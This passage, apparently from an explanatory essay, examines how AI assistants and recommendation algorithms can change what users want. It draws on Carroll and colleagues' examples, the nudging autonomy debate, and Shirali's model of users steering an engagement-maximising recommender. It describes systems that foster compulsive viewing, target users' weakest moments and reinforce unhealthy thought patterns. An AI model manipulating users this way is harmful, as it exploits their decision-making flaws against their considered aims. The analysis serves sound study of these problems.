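Judging by the user's earlier self can still lead a system to change the user, even though it gives the system no credit for winning over the changed self. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, and his AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he will hate being a poet if he becomes one.

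An assistant that maximises his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there. It will then score every step as a success even though he is unhappy throughout. An assistant that takes his future unhappiness into account may leave him alone, but then he never does what he now cares about most. Neither approach is obviously right, because people sometimes choose hard lives for reasons other than happiness, but it also seems wrong to hold a man to an ambition he has given up.

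The earlier self may also have poor judgement. In another example from the paper, a therapy chatbot learns what a man called Charlie wants at the start of treatment and keeps giving him that. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at first, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main purpose of a therapy chatbot or an educational assistant. A reluctant piano pupil might score her lessons at −4 now and +6 in five years, the same scores as the compulsive feed. As with Bob and the personal trainer, the scores alone don't distinguish the lessons from the feed, so a rule based only on them will either allow the feed or forbid the lessons.

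One way to distinguish the lessons from the feed is to ask what the earlier self thinks of the change. The paper notes that its model can't express such preferences directly. Suppose the pupil wants to become someone who loves music, and values that change at 7. Her score for the lessons is then −4 + 7 = +3, so both selves approve. People don't sign up for a video feed to develop a compulsion, so the feed would get no such bonus. This distinction seems the most promising, but it doesn't cover every case. Young children can't judge what kind of adult they should become, and even adults often don't know what it will be like to have a taste they lack.

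People also try to limit their own later choices, for example by setting time limits on their phone apps. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later orders it to help her buy some. Obeying the new order would make her earlier request pointless, but refusing would overrule the person now using the assistant. They doubt that any single objective can settle such cases. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a general theory of how to do it.

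### The autonomy objection to nudging

Some critics object to nudges even when the user ends up better off. In 2010, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued that a nudge that relies on flaws in people's decision-making reduces their control over their own choices, even if it leaves every option open. A default, for example, works partly because people don't weigh their options, whereas a discount gives a shopper a reason to buy that she can weigh and reject.

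Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging in their 2008 book *Nudge*, reply that options have to be presented in some way. A cafeteria has to put some food first, and a video site has to put something at the top of the page. They argue that if every arrangement influences people, the designer might as well choose one that helps them.

The reply answers the demand that a site have no influence at all, but it doesn't justify every form of influence. A site must show things in some order, but it doesn't have to use autoplay or learn what time of night each user is least able to resist a notification. It could also let users choose the order or explain to them how the order is set. An objection based on control is therefore much stronger against a program that searches for each person's weak moments than against a fixed page layout.

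Users may also come to approve of a nudge after living with it. Their approval is some evidence that they are better off, but it is weaker evidence if the nudge helped produce it. For example, someone who has watched the compulsive feed for a year may sincerely say she is glad it kept her from leaving.

### Can users steer the system themselves?

A user whose impulses conflict with her considered aims might try to train the algorithm to serve those aims. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how hard this is. In the model, the user's reflective side decides whether to start an item, and her impulsive side decides how long she continues. The algorithm is designed to keep her engaged for as long as possible and learns from what she starts.

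Suppose she wants calm music while she works. A calm song is worth $r_b = 10$ to her. Songs by her favourite singer distract her and are worth only $r_a = 8$, but once she starts them she listens for twice as long, so the algorithm plays them. If she refuses them, she gets nothing now, but the algorithm learns to play calm music from then on.

How much she cares about later songs determines whether this is worthwhile. If each song counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before it, refusing is worth $\gamma r_b/(1-\gamma)$ and giving in is worth $r_a/(1-\gamma)$. She should refuse if $\gamma r_b > r_a$, which is the same as

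$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

The left side is roughly the number of songs she looks ahead, and the right side is 10/2 = 5. If she looks ahead more than five songs, she steers the algorithm. Otherwise she listens to the singer, and the algorithm in effect steers her. The closer the tempting option is to the better one, the further ahead she has to look.

This threshold applies when the algorithm can't easily tell her apart from the many users who do want the singer. If enough users share her aim, the algorithm may play calm music without her giving up anything important to her. The burden therefore falls mainly on people with less common aims.

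A small extra signal can make steering easier. Suppose the app adds a "not what I want" button, and the effort of pressing it lowers her utility by 0.5. She can now press it and still play the singer half the time, which gives her 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 = 3.5 in the first round instead of nothing. She then has to look only 3.25 songs ahead, down from 5. The button helps because she no longer has to give up all of the singer's music to show the app what she wants.

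Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has already learned how they behave. Real users know less, and the model has not been tested on them. In the music player experiment, people did try to steer their recommendations, but earlier research cited in the Twitter audit found that users often struggle to get the recommendations they say they want, even with buttons meant for that.

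The model also holds the user's aims fixed during a session. If months of listening raised the value she places on the singer's songs from 8 to 9.5, she would have to look ahead 10/0.5 = 20 songs instead of 5. She would still prefer calm music while working, but would be much less likely to insist on it. If the value rose above 10, she would no longer want to steer the algorithm away from the singer's songs.
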